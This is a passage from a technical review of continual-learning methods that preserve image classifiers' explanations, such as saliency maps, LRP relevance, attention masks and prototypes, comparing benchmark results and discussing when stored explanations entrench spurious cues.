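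Differences in set-up could also account for a lead of this size. Elisha and colleagues ran each baseline with its original code and recommended settings, so DER++ and RRR may have differed in ways other than what they stored. Even small differences can affect accuracy. One variant of their own method, which they describe as very similar to RRR with a slightly different distance function, scored 80.1 per cent on CUB-200 with a vision transformer, against 78.1 for the corresponding version of RRR.

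RRR had a larger lead over DER++ when the network started from random weights instead of weights pretrained on ImageNet. On CUB-200, RRR reached 49.84 per cent and DER++ reached 48.23. On PartImageNet, a collection of objects with labelled parts, RRR reached 51.34 per cent and DER++ reached 49.82. A lead of about 1.5 points is still small next to the 5 to 6 points that DER++ gained over plain replay in the same tests.

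Stored explanations gave their strongest result when RRR used LRP instead of Grad-CAM. This version beat DER++ by 1.3 to 1.8 points on the five main benchmarks, well beyond the variation between runs. On CUB-200, it reached 73.25 per cent accuracy, with 8.42 points of forgetting. The choice of explainer therefore mattered more than the choice between storing logits and storing Grad-CAM maps.

Even so, this result does not fully separate the effect of preserving explanations from that of preserving outputs. The scores in an LRP map add up to about the logit of the class it explains, so a network that reproduces an old map also roughly reproduces that logit, unless the software rescales the maps. RRR with LRP may owe part of its lead to preserving both explanations and outputs.

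Elisha and colleagues did not test DER++ with stored maps, which would show directly whether the maps raise its accuracy. The nearest evidence comes from the original experiments, because iCaRL, EEIL and BiC, a method that corrects the bias towards new classes, already use output distillation. On ImageNet100, RRR raised accuracy from 63.5 to 68.1 per cent for iCaRL, from 75.4 to 77.0 for EEIL and from 81.1 to 84.1 for BiC. This suggests that maps can improve accuracy beyond what distillation achieves alone, although none of the three methods distils in the same way as DER++.

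### One image per class and a single pass

RRR did worse in another rerun, reported in *Saliency Guided Experience Packing for Replay in Continual Learning* by Saha and Roy, who also had a competing method. Their bird experiment had 20 tasks of ten species each. They used the first three tasks to choose settings and the other 17 to train and evaluate. The buffer held only one or two photographs per species, and the network trained for a single pass. At test time the network was told the task, so it had only ten species to choose from.

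| Photographs per species in the buffer | Plain replay | DER++ | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 65.0 ± 1.0 | 66.8 ± 1.4 | 62.9 ± 1.3 |
| Two | 68.3 ± 1.1 | 70.7 ± 0.6 | 67.1 ± 1.3 |

RRR scored below plain replay in both cases and almost 4 points below DER++. That gap is much larger than RRR's lead in the 2026 rerun. The plain-replay figure for one photograph comes from an earlier paper, but Saha and Roy produced the DER++ and RRR figures themselves. They tuned RRR's learning rate as well as its penalty weight, so weak tuning is not an obvious explanation for its lower scores either.

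The short training may have hurt RRR in particular. After a single pass through 300 photographs, the network may not yet have learned to use good evidence for a species, but RRR fixes the reference map at that point. Stored logits have the same weakness, but they contain information about every class. A warbler's logits show that the network scores "vireo" above "gull" for that image, whereas its Grad-CAM map covers only "warbler". Buzzega and colleagues suggest that this information is why DER++ still performs well when the buffer is very small. A small random buffer may contain no images of some classes, so plain replay has no examples to preserve them with. They conjecture that the scores stored with other images still contain some information about the missing classes.

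### Vision transformers

Elisha and colleagues also tested RRR on a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another through attention. The transformer had learned from a larger version of ImageNet, and the buffer again held 1,000 images. One version of RRR used Grad-CAM adapted to transformers, and another used AttnLRP, a form of LRP designed for attention layers. The researchers compared RRR with MOS and PLAN, adapter methods that learn new tasks mainly by training small added modules, and gave both a replay buffer too.

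| Final accuracy, per cent | RRR | RRR with AttnLRP | MOS with replay | PLAN with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 76.94 | 78.09 | 78.82 | 79.24 |
| DomainNet | 78.32 | 78.47 | 79.03 | 78.62 |
| ImageNet-R | 78.83 | 79.48 | 80.92 | 80.13 |
| ImageNet-A | 60.52 | 63.02 | 67.84 | 65.48 |
| ObjectNet | 70.19 | 71.61 | 73.62 | 72.85 |

RRR trails the better of the two adapter methods on every benchmark, by 0.7 points on DomainNet and 7.3 on ImageNet-A. Using AttnLRP narrows the gaps but closes none. Even without a buffer, MOS scored 61.34 per cent on ImageNet-A and 71.53 per cent on ObjectNet, higher than the Grad-CAM version of RRR on both.

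RRR also depended more on its buffer than PLAN and MOS did. When the buffer shrank from 1,000 images to 200 on ImageNet-R, RRR's accuracy fell from 78.83 to 71.48 per cent, while PLAN lost 2.4 points and MOS lost 3.6. RRR with 200 images scored about the same as plain replay with 1,000 (72.27 per cent).

The penalty can still help transformers. At the full buffer size, RRR beat plain replay by 6.6 points on ImageNet-R and 6.0 on CUB-200. The adapter methods change the network in a different way and could be combined with an explanation penalty, but Elisha and colleagues did not try this. They also did not run DER++ on the transformer, so they compared stored outputs with stored explanations only on ResNet-18.

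### Separating the explanation from the rest of the penalty

Unlike plain replay, RRR adds a penalty that slows change in the network, holds certain late features in place, and uses more computation on each stored image. Any of these could reduce forgetting whether or not the maps capture the network's reasons. Neither Ebrahimi and colleagues nor Elisha and colleagues tested random or shuffled reference maps, a matched penalty on features, or plain replay with the same computing time. The only control either team ran on the maps themselves was to change the explainer.

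Random maps matter because of a result from visual question answering, in which a network answers written questions about images. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods, HINT and SCR, that train a network to be most sensitive to the image regions people consider relevant. The test set had a different distribution of answers from the training set, so guessing from the wording of the question would lower a network's score. The baseline scored 40.1 per cent, HINT 48.2 and SCR 49.1, so both methods seemed to have made the network use the relevant regions.

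Shrestha and colleagues then replaced the human judgements with random scores, drawing new ones on every pass through the data. HINT's accuracy was 48.1 per cent and SCR's was 49.2. When they inverted the human scores, so that irrelevant regions counted as important, the results were 48.0 and 49.2. None of these results differed significantly, in the statistical sense, from those of the original versions. The researchers conclude that the penalties helped by making the network fit its training data less closely, which weakened its tendency to guess from the question. A simpler penalty that used no image regions reached 48.9 per cent.

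The same explanation doesn't automatically apply to RRR. A looser fit helped in the question-answering test because the patterns in the training data were misleading, but in continual learning a looser fit to old tasks is part of the forgetting problem. A random reference map would also be an unfair control for RRR, because it would pull the network away from what it had learned, whereas a real reference map exactly matches the network at the time it is stored.

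A fairer control would keep the late feature maps but combine them with fixed random weights instead of Grad-CAM's $\alpha$ values. Each resulting map would also contain 49 numbers and match the network at the time of storage, but it would not explain any prediction. If a penalty on these maps worked as well as RRR, the benefit would come from keeping the features stable.

*PODNet* (2020) includes a similar comparison. The network first learned 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and then the other 50 one at a time, with a buffer of 20 images per old class. Every version penalized changes in the network's final feature vector, and all but the first added one more penalty. The table gives accuracy averaged over all stages of training, first with the network's ordinary classifier and then with one that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average features.

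| Further penalty on changes in | Ordinary classifier | Nearest-average classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.98 | 53.29 |
| Grad-CAM maps | 52.48 | 54.13 |
| The sum of the feature maps at each position | 54.64 | 57.21 |
| The total of each feature map, without positions | 55.95 | 58.80 |
| Feature maps summed along rows and along columns | 57.98 | 61.40 |

The Grad-CAM penalty made little difference. A penalty on the sum of the feature maps, which is much like a Grad-CAM map without the weights that tie it to a class, did better with both classifiers. A penalty that did not depend on location did better still. In this experiment, preserving features helped considerably more than preserving an explanation.

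The comparison only approximates a test of RRR. The Grad-CAM penalty in *PODNet* compares the network's current maps with those it produced just before the latest step, while RRR uses maps stored when the network first learned each image. The feature penalties act on several layers, which may explain part of their advantage. The table also has no standard deviations. Running the same comparison with RRR's stored maps would show whether these differences matter.

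As a control for their patch-storing method, Saha and Roy stored random patches instead of those identified by Grad-CAM as most important. Accuracy on the bird photographs fell from 72.1 to 67.4 per cent, so Grad-CAM was useful for deciding which patches to keep. This does not show that penalizing later changes in the Grad-CAM map is useful, because their method has no such penalty.

Elisha and colleagues gave every replay method the same number of stored images but did not equalise computing time. Plain replay could make extra updates in the time RRR takes to compute its maps. DER++ also does more work than plain replay. The version in *Continual Learning without Continual Training*, for example, draws two separate batches from the buffer at each update, one to match the old logits and one to relearn the labels. This additional work on old images could explain part of the gain that DER++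 and RRR show over plain replay.

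## Other ways to hold a model's evidence constant

RRR needs stored images, but privacy rules or limited storage can prevent keeping them. Some methods therefore compare maps on images from the new task. Others limit changes to the weights or use a classifier whose explanation is part of its calculation.

### Comparing maps on new images

*Learning without Memorizing* (Dhar, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced a penalty on changed maps before RRR did, and it uses no old images. The method, LwM, runs the new task's images through a frozen copy of the old network, as Learning without Forgetting does, but compares the two networks' Grad-CAM maps as well as their outputs. Suppose a network that knows warblers is now learning gulls. On a photograph of a gull, the old network's map for "warbler" marks the parts of the gull that most resemble a warbler. The penalty grows if the new network's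 map for "warbler" marks other parts.

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{D}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{AD}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{AD}} = \sum_{j}\left|\frac{Q^{\text{old}}_j}{\lVert Q^{\text{old}}\rVert_2} - \frac{Q^{\text{new}}_j}{\lVert Q^{\text{new}}\rVert_2}\right|.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{D}}$ is output distillation for the old classes, $Q_j$ is cell $j$ of a Grad-CAM map, and $\lVert Q\rVert_2$ is the length of the map as a vector. Dividing each map by its own length removes its overall strength, as cosine similarity does. Dhar and colleagues describe the calculation this way, but their printed formula divides both maps by the length of the old one. With that formula, the doubled map from the earlier worked example would have a penalty of about 1.2 instead of zero.

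A gull belongs to none of the old classes, so LwM has to choose which old class to explain. Dhar and colleagues choose the one that the network in training scores highest. The survey *Class-incremental learning* (2020) describes the choice as using the old network's scores instead. The difference could matter because the scores of the network in training change, so the penalty could switch from one class to another between updates.

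Dhar and colleagues argue that maps show changes that outputs don't. For a photograph of a dial telephone, two later networks had the same distillation loss, 0.09, although one's map had stayed on the telephone and the other's had moved off it. They tested LwM on 100 ImageNet classes, added ten at a time, and counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the five highest-scoring. LwM beat output distillation alone by more than 30 per cent from 40 classes on, and by more than 50 per cent at 100 classes.

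However, the map penalty could not replace output distillation. Without the distillation term, accuracy at 60 classes was 26.8 per cent, compared with 97.2 per cent for the full method. A likely reason is that dividing out a map's strength leaves the penalty with no direct limit on the size of a class's score. The new classes can then outscore "warbler" even if the map for "warbler" stays the same.

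Like Learning without Forgetting, LwM works less well when the new images represent the old ones poorly. Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2022) object in *Task-Adaptive Saliency Guidance for Exemplar-free Class Incremental Learning* that the gap in meaning between old and new classes makes LwM's targets inaccurate. LwM also replaces the frozen copy after every task, so unlike RRR, it lets small changes accumulate. *D3Former* (2022) trains a network that combines convolution with attention. It also compares Grad-CAM maps with those of the previous step, but only on stored images. Using stored images avoids the gap in meaning but requires a buffer.

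### Keeping maps on the object

Liu and colleagues do without old maps altogether. The targets in their own method, TASS, come from CSNet, a small separate network that finds the most conspicuous object in a picture. TASS traces the outline of that object, thickens it and penalises the classifier for Grad-CAM saliency that falls on it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{boundary}} = -\frac{\sum_j B_j \log(1 - S_j)}{\sum_j B_j}.$$

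$B_j$ is 1 for pixels on the thickened outline and 0 elsewhere, and $S_j$ is the classifier's saliency at pixel $j$. An outline pixel with saliency 0.1 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with saliency 0.9 adds about 2.3. The term discourages the saliency map from spreading across the edge of the bird into the leaves, but it doesn't restrict movement within the bird or penalize saliency on leaves far from the outline.

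TASS has two further components that act on the features. A decoder attached to the classifier has to reproduce CSNet's object map and outline from the classifier's features, an objective that stays the same while the classes change. TASS also lays random blurred ellipses over a tenth of the feature channels during training, so that the network learns to tolerate disturbances like those that later tasks might cause.

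Liu and colleagues trained a network on 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and then on the other 50 in ten tasks. SSRE, a strong method that stores no images, reached a final accuracy of 55.0 per cent. Adding TASS raised this to 57.9 per cent, still without stored images. Adding RRR instead raised it to only 55.7 per cent, even with 20 stored images per class.

In this comparison, TASS used CSNet, which brings in knowledge about objects that RRR doesn't have. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the concern about fairness and tested a version of TASS whose targets came from a network trained from scratch on the current task's images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, that version reached 42.1 per cent, compared with 40.0 for SSRE alone and 43.9 for TASS with CSNet, so about half of the gain remained without the outside knowledge.

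Some of the gain may also have little to do with which parts of the image the map highlights. When the researchers added one component at a time to SSRE on CIFAR-100, accuracy reached 56.7 per cent with the random ellipses, 56.2 with the decoder and 55.8 with the boundary penalty. The ellipses gave the highest accuracy, although they do not compare a map with a target.

Liu and colleagues checked the maps directly by measuring their overlap with attention maps from DINO, a separately trained network whose attention tends to follow objects. For the first of the ten tasks, TASS raised the overlap from 47.4 to 75.2 per cent. This is evidence that the classifier's maps lay on the object, but not that its reasons stayed the same. A classifier that switched from using a warbler's bill to using its wing could score as well as one that kept using the bill.

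### Protecting attention in vision transformers

A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers called a token, and adds a class token that gathers information for the final decision. In each layer, attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others. If the rows of $X$ are the tokens and $D$ is the length of a token, the layer computes

$$Q = XW_q,\quad K = XW_k,\quad V = XW_v,\quad A = \frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D}},\quad F = \text{softmax}(A)\,V.$$

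The softmax turns each row of scores in $A$ into attention weights that add up to 1, and $F$ is the resulting weighted mixture of tokens. Training on a new task changes $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$, and so changes which patches the class token draws on in old images.

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Retention for Continual Learning with Vision Transformers*, would ideally forbid any change in the attention maps of old images. Since that would require keeping the images, they alter the gradients instead:

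1. After each task, run its images through the network and calculate how much the class token draws on each patch at each layer. Multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers, with the identity matrix added to each, includes the indirect routes through other tokens.
2. Sort the patches by this score and set a threshold where the curve bends most sharply into its plateau of high values. Give the patches above the threshold a 0 and the others a 1.
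3. Average these masks over images, classes and past tasks, which gives values between 0 and 1.
4. During the next task, multiply the gradients by the mask before they reach the weights.

For $W_q$, the altered gradient is

$$\nabla W_q' = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\,X^{\top}\big(\nabla A \odot M\big)K,$$

where $\nabla A$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention scores, $M$ is the mask and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. A 0 in the mask stops that patch's attention score from influencing the update. Adam, the optimiser that Lu and colleagues use, computes each step from a running record of past gradients, so a smaller gradient doesn't guarantee a smaller step. They therefore scale every step by the ratio of the masked gradient to the original one.

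To measure attention drift, they compared each first-task image's current attention map with its map just after the first task, and divided the size of the difference by the size of the original map. After ten tasks, the drift was 6.0 per cent with masking and 25.9 per cent with plain sequential fine-tuning. The next table gives results for the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, split into ten tasks, and includes two controls that mask different patches.

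| Patches masked | Final accuracy, per cent | Forgetting, points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.43 | 44.31 |
| Attended in earlier tasks | 81.17 | 4.84 |
| Random, same number | 73.27 | 4.22 |
| Not attended in earlier tasks | 69.55 | 7.56 |

Lu and colleagues conclude from the controls that masking the attended regions is necessary. The choice of patches clearly mattered for accuracy, but random masks still achieved three quarters of the accuracy gain. They also led to slightly less forgetting than masking the attended patches, and did so on DomainNet too. Most of the protection against forgetting therefore seems to come from restricting the updates at all. Masking the attended patches apparently leaves the network freer to learn new classes than random masking does. Lu and colleagues do not report attention drift for the random masks, so it is unclear whether low drift causes low forgetting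 or is another result of smaller updates.

The mask also records positions rather than content. If warblers sat on the left of some old photographs and on the right of others, the averaged mask covers both sides, regardless of what a new photograph shows there. Protection weakened over long sequences. With 100 tasks, forgetting rose to 12.9 points on ImageNet-R and 25.6 on DomainNet, although accuracy was still higher than that of the seven methods Lu and colleagues ran for comparison.

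### Freezing the units behind a decision

An explainer can also identify which parts of a network to keep unchanged during further training. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining How Deep Neural Networks Forget by Deep Visualization*, used visualisations to choose which parts to freeze. Ede, Baghdadlian and colleagues (2022), in *Explain to Not Forget*, chose them using the relevance scores that LRP assigns to neurons and filters.

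After training on a task, Ede and colleagues compute the relevance of each unit over a small sample of the task's images. They then switch off the least relevant units, a few at a time, until accuracy has dropped by 2 per cent. The units still active are the ones the task needs, so they set the learning rate of those units to zero. They switch the other units back on and leave them free to learn the next task. The method needs no old images once it has chosen the units to freeze, and it does not use explanation maps in the loss.

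They tested this on photographs of faces in eight age groups, with the four youngest groups as the first task and the four oldest as the second. The network was given the task label at test time. With ordinary training, accuracy on the first task fell from 64.4 to 18.7 per cent after the second. With freezing, it rose slightly, from 62.5 to 62.9 per cent, but accuracy on the second task was 50.0 per cent, compared with 58.2 per cent under ordinary training. The researchers used test images both to compute relevance and to decide when to stop switching units off, so the figures for old tasks may be slightly too favourable.

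The number of free units also falls as the network learns more tasks. In the face experiment, 54.5 per cent of the units were free after the first task and 29.4 per cent after the second. A small network learning ten versions of handwritten digits, each with the pixels scrambled differently, had less than 10 per cent free after two tasks. Its final mean accuracy was 75.0 per cent, compared with 77.0 per cent for ordinary training. A network with few free units can still learn by reusing frozen features. On CIFAR-100, this worked better when each task mixed unrelated classes than when each grouped similar ones, probably because mixed early tasks produce more widely useful features.

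Ede and colleagues also compared LRP maps before and after the second task. Before it, the network counted one woman's glasses as evidence for the correct age group. After ordinary training, the same part of her face counted against that group, whereas with freezing the glasses still counted in favour. A few such examples fit the claim that freezing prevents a drift in reasoning, but they don't measure how often it does so. Freezing also doesn't fix the whole computation, because the other units, once back on, can still send signals to the frozen ones, and those signals change as the free units learn.

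### Explanations built into the classifier

All the explainers so far analyse a network that would work the same way without them. A prototype-based classifier instead computes its decision from the quantities that make up its explanation. A prototype is a learned description of a part of an image, such as a yellow throat. The network divides a photograph into a grid and compares every cell with every prototype. The best match in the photograph becomes the prototype's score, and the class score is a weighted sum of prototype scores. The explanation for "yellow warbler" is a list of matches, each pairing a part of the photograph with a prototype.

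Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues (2023), in *ICICLE*, adapted such a classifier to continual learning without stored images. Each class has ten prototypes, each with a weight of 1, and every new task adds its own set. If $d$ is the distance between a prototype and a grid cell in the network's internal space, their similarity is

$$\text{sim} = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is a very small number that prevents division by zero. To keep old prototypes stable, ICICLE runs images from the new task through the current network and a frozen copy of the previous one. It then adds the penalty

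$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IR}} = \sum_{i,j}\big|\text{sim}^{\text{old}}_{i,j} - \text{sim}^{\text{new}}_{i,j}\big|\,S_{i,j}.$$

The mask $S$ is 1 only for whichever of the 49 grid cells best matches the prototype. The logarithm makes the penalty strict for close matches and loose for distant ones. Moving a cell from a distance of 0.1 to 0.2 changes the similarity by about 0.6, but moving it from 5.0 to 5.1 changes it by only about 0.003. The network can therefore alter how it represents parts that never resembled the prototype.

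Rymarczyk and colleagues measured stability as the overlap between a prototype's similarity map when the network first learned the prototype and its map after later tasks. The overlap is the area the two maps share divided by the area that either covers. For comparison, they added several older methods to the same kind of classifier. The table shows the results for the 200 bird species split into four tasks, with accuracy measured after the last task.

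| | Map overlap, per cent | Accuracy, task given | Accuracy, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 15.1 | 22.9 | 17.7 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 18.8 | 30.1 | 21.9 |
| LwM | 32.5 | 45.2 | 18.0 |
| EWC | 33.4 | 44.5 | 21.3 |
| ICICLE | 72.8 | 65.4 | 35.0 |

ICICLE's high overlap is partly expected, because its penalty acts on the similarities that make up the maps. More surprisingly, LwM kept maps more stable than Learning without Forgetting did, but no more stable than EWC, which uses no explanations. Map overlap roughly followed accuracy when the network was given the task label. But when the network had to choose among all 200 species, LwM was less accurate than Learning without Forgetting despite its more stable maps.

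ICICLE shows that stable evidence is not enough for a correct answer. The maps of its first-task prototypes kept an overlap of 70.5 per cent. Yet in one run, before a final correction, the network recognised only 2.8 per cent of first-task birds among all the species, compared with 51.4 per cent when it was given each image's task. The newer prototypes produced higher scores. The correction adds a constant to the scores of each earlier task, chosen so that about 10 per cent of the latest task's images switch to that task. This raised first-task accuracy to 23.3 per cent but lowered last-task accuracy from 57.5 to 48.6 per cent.

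The starting position of new prototypes also mattered. Rymarczyk and colleagues place them near old ones because they assume that a new species' wing differs only slightly from a known wing. When they started new prototypes far from the old ones, the new prototypes tended to settle on the background. The penalty would then have preserved those background prototypes in later tasks.

ICICLE grows with every task. In *CIP-Net*, published in December 2025, Di Valerio, Proietti and colleagues (2025), in *CIP-Net*, replace the separate sets with one fixed pool of prototypes that all tasks share. Each prototype is a channel of the network's last feature map. At every position in the image, the channels compete for a total activation of 1, and a prototype's score is its highest activation at any position. Since later tasks reuse the same pool, they could easily change what an old prototype responds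 to. CIP-Net counters this with a stability term:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \sum_{t<\hat{t}}\frac{1}{|I^t|}\sum_{d\in I^t}\Big(\max_c |w^t_{d,c}|\Big)\,\big\lVert f^{\hat{t}}_d - f^t_d\big\rVert_2.$$

Here $\hat{t}$ is the current task, $I^t$ is the set of prototypes that earlier task $t$ used often, and $w^t_{d,c}$ is the weight of prototype $d$ for class $c$. The last factor is the distance between the prototype's features in the current network and in a frozen earlier one. The penalty is strongest for prototypes with a large weight for some old class, so rarely used prototypes can still change freely. Other terms make two altered versions of the same image activate the same prototypes. They also favor using only a few prototypes per class and discourage reusing the old classes' combinations for new classes.

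Removing the stability term lowered accuracy on the first of four bird tasks from 83 to 14 per cent when the network was told which task it was doing. Average accuracy over all classes fell from 47 to 27 per cent. The stability term is a penalty on the same quantities that the classifier uses to make its decisions.

CIP-Net's lead over ICICLE is harder to interpret because CIP-Net also used a newer underlying network. With four tasks, CIP-Net scored 46.9 per cent over all classes using ConvNeXt-tiny, while ICICLE scored 35.0 using ResNet-34. When Di Valerio and colleagues ran CIP-Net with ResNet-34, it scored 37 per cent, against ICICLE's 35. They attribute their improvements mainly to reduced forgetting, but with four tasks most of the lead disappears without the newer network.

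The CIP-Net paper measures explanation drift by recording how strongly early prototypes respond to given images as training continues. Activations stayed mostly stable on average, compared with both the first task and the previous one. Among the individual prototypes shown, most have maps that hardly change over four tasks, but a rare one drifted despite the penalty. The analysis covers only the complete CIP-Net, so it doesn't show how much more the prototypes would have drifted without the stability term.

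The advantage of this design is that the explanation always covers the whole final step. If a prototype's score and weight stay the same, so does its contribution to the class, apart from the rescaling that CIP-Net applies to all scores. A Grad-CAM map doesn't guarantee this. The penalties also don't require differentiating through a gradient, because prototype scores are ordinary layer outputs.

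However, a deep network still computes the prototype score from the photograph, and people must infer what a prototype means from the image patches that activate it most. Suppose a prototype responds to yellow plumage and, after a later task, to yellow flowers as well. Its activation on old warbler photographs could stay the same, so comparing those activations would show no drift, even though a flower could now count as evidence for "warbler". Both ICICLE and CIP-Net apply their penalties only to images of the current task, which may not reveal such a shift.

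A stable prototype is not necessarily a good one. Di Valerio and colleagues protect the prototypes that the network uses most often, and they note that these may represent sky or sea. A "sea" prototype helps to identify seabirds in the bird collection, but it would mislead the network about a gull in a car park.

### Saliency maps used for other purposes

Some continual-learning methods use saliency without penalising changes in the model's reasons. In *Saliency Guided Experience Packing for Replay in Continual Learning*, Saha and Roy slide a window over an image's Grad-CAM map and store the patch with the highest average saliency. If the window has half the image's width and height, four patches take up the memory of one image. The method gives priority to patches that the network still classifies correctly when zeros replace the rest of the image.

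Cutting away the foliage prevents the network from using it to classify the replayed patch, but the network can still change which part of the patch it relies on, as long as it gives the right label.

In *Selective Attention-Based Modulation for Continual Learning*, Bellitto, Proietto Salanitri and colleagues (2024) train a second network to predict a different kind of saliency, where a person would look in a picture. They found that its predictions did not get worse over a sequence of tasks, and even improved slightly, while classification accuracy dropped. Their method therefore multiplies the classifier's features, layer by layer, by the saliency network's corresponding features. The saliency network learns only from its own targets, so the classification loss cannot alter it.

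Bellitto and colleagues report that adding this to existing methods raises accuracy by up to about 20 points and improves robustness to spurious cues. The multiplication strengthens features in places where people tend to look, but the classifier can still change which of those features it relies on. They also found that maps of the classifier's own evidence, such as those from Grad-CAM, tend to degrade over time because they depend on a network that is forgetting.

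## When the stored explanation is wrong or out of date

An explanation-consistency penalty helps only when the reasons it preserves are good. A stored map can be wrong from the start because the network learned a spurious cue. It can also go out of date when a new class makes the old evidence useless.

### How a mistake becomes the target

When Ebrahimi and colleagues store an image and its map, they don't check whether the network classified the image correctly or whether the map lies on the object. In their bird experiment, just after each task, the map of the network trained with RRR peaked on the bird in 82.1 per cent of the test photographs it classified correctly, and outside the bird in the rest. These photographs weren't the stored ones, and a peak outside the bird's outline doesn't prove that the network relied on the background. Still, the buffer probably held a fair number of maps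 that peaked off the bird.

Elisha and colleagues call the result a "self-referential drift loop", because training compares the network's later maps with one that the network itself produced. The small network from the earlier worked example shows how this might happen over three tasks. Its score for "warbler" is a weighted sum of a plumage map and a foliage map. In the saliency map, each part of the photograph gets a quarter of the corresponding weight.

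1. The first task has warblers among leaves and gulls over the sea. Leaves are enough to tell them apart, and the network settles on weights of 1.2 for plumage and 2.8 for foliage. RRR stores a map with 0.3 on the bird and 0.7 on the leaves.
2. The second task adds vireos, which also sit among leaves, so the label loss now favours plumage. Suppose plain replay would move the warbler weights to 3.2 and 0.8, for a map of 0.8 and 0.2. RRR gives this better map a penalty of |0.8 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.7| = 1.0, and the weights stop partway, at 2.0 and 2.0. Leaves now add 0.5 to the warbler score of every leafy photograph, including those of vireos. An easy way for the vireo score to keep up is to count leaves as well, and RRR then stores vireo maps that include them.
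3. The third task adds finches at garden feeders, while the penalty holds both the warbler and the vireo maps on leaves. A warbler on a bare wire now scores only 2.0 × ¼ = 0.5 for "warbler". If it scores 0.6 for "finch", the network gets it wrong. With the weights from plain replay, it would have scored 0.8 for "warbler".

The penalty never pushes the warbler map past the stored 0.7, so it preserves the original mistake without enlarging it. The harm spreads because other classes adapt to the mistake and their maps enter the buffer too. Elisha and colleagues infer this loop from how RRR works and do not measure it directly, for example by storing deliberately bad maps and tracking their effect on later tasks.

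### Evidence that early mistakes persist

Early mistakes can persist even without a penalty on explanations. To study this, Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the Truth?*, built ConCon, a dataset of computer-generated scenes. Each scene has four simple objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if they include a sphere and a small cube. This rule holds in all three tasks, but each task also has its own spurious cue. In the first task, a blue object appears in every "yes" scene and in none of the "no" scenes. The cue is a metal object in the second task and a large object in the third.

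In the strict version of ConCon, the cue from one task can appear in either kind of scene in the others. Write $g$ for the true rule, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ for the cues, and $r$ for the rule the network learns. If $r$ is right on all three tasks, then

$$g \wedge (c_1 \vee c_2 \vee c_3)\;\Rightarrow\; r \;\Rightarrow\; g \vee (c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge c_3).$$

The network must answer "yes" when the true rule holds and at least one cue is present. When the true rule doesn't hold, it can answer "yes" only if all three cues are present. The simplest rule that fits is $g$ itself, so the three tasks together contain enough information to reject the cues. The table shows accuracy on scenes where the cues no longer predict the answer and guessing would score 50 per cent.

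| Training of a ResNet-18 | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| All three tasks at once | 95.7 |
| In sequence, keeping all earlier data | 72.6 |
| In sequence, with a buffer of 100 images | 51.0 |

The networks in the first two rows were trained on the same data in total. The one that learned the tasks one after another still scored 23 points lower, apparently because it first learned to rely on "blue" and never fully stopped.

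In a second version, each cue appears only in its own task. Replay then kept accuracy on the first two tasks at 100.0 and 99.6 per cent, but the network scored 50.1 per cent on the scenes without reliable cues, so it had forgotten almost nothing and still had not learned the rule. Training on all the tasks at once did no better, because checking for anything blue, metal or large gives the right answer on every training scene. Busch and colleagues did not test an explanation penalty, but one that kept the network's map on the blue object would presumably make the mistake harder to correct.

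Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, found that such harm grows with the strength of the protection. In one experiment, the first task was biased, with some classes mostly in colour and others mostly in greyscale, and the second task was balanced. They then counted how many correct answers on the second task became wrong when only the colouring changed. The bias from the first task carried over, more strongly when a method's settings favoured keeping old knowledge over learning new things. On photographs of faces, ordinary training on the second task erased the first task's bias, whereas continual-learning methods tended to keep it.

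When Lee and colleagues put the bias in the second task instead, the pattern reversed on two of their three datasets, and the methods that favoured old knowledge protected the first task from the new bias. The study did not test RRR, but the same trade-off should apply to it. A penalty that keeps a network relying on the plumage when new photographs would shift it to the leaves will also keep it relying on the leaves if it started there.

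### When the right evidence changes

An explanation that was correct when it was stored can also become outdated. Suppose a network learns to tell dogs from cats by their longer muzzles, and a later task adds wolves. Wolves have long muzzles too, so the network now needs other evidence to recognise a dog. The reference map for each stored dog image still highlights the muzzle, and RRR penalises the network for departing from that map.

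Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, calls a feature like this a "local spurious feature", meaning one that correlates with the label within one task but not across all tasks. The leaves behind the warbler just happened to be in the photographs, whereas dogs really do have long muzzles. The muzzle stops being useful only because the set of classes has grown.

To separate this problem from forgetting, Lesort designed an experiment in which forgetting was impossible. The experiment used a frozen pretrained network with a separate linear classifier for each of five tasks, and each classifier was frozen once trained. Accuracy was much lower when the network had to choose among all classes than when it chose only among the classes of one task.

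Some of this drop is expected because the choice is harder. To estimate how much, Lesort ran the same test with a nearest-average classifier, which doesn't select any features as more useful than others, and its accuracy dropped much less. The linear classifier's accuracy dropped about as much when differences in the overall size of the weights were removed, so badly matched scores were not the cause. Lesort concludes that the linear classifiers had selected features that worked only within their own task. Some of what researchers count as forgetting may therefore occur because the old reasons don't distinguish old classes from new ones, and preserving those reasons would not help.

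Lesort recommends replay because it shows the network old and new classes together, which lets it revise its choice of features. RRR includes replay, so in the dog example the label loss pushes the network towards the new evidence while the penalty pushes it back towards the old. The Grad-CAM map is coarse, so the network has some room to change which evidence it uses if the old and new evidence fall in the same cell. New bird species also often require new distinctions, and RRR still beat plain replay in most of the bird experiments. In those cases, the benefit of stable maps outweighed any harm from outdated ones.

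### Representational drift and the cost of anchoring

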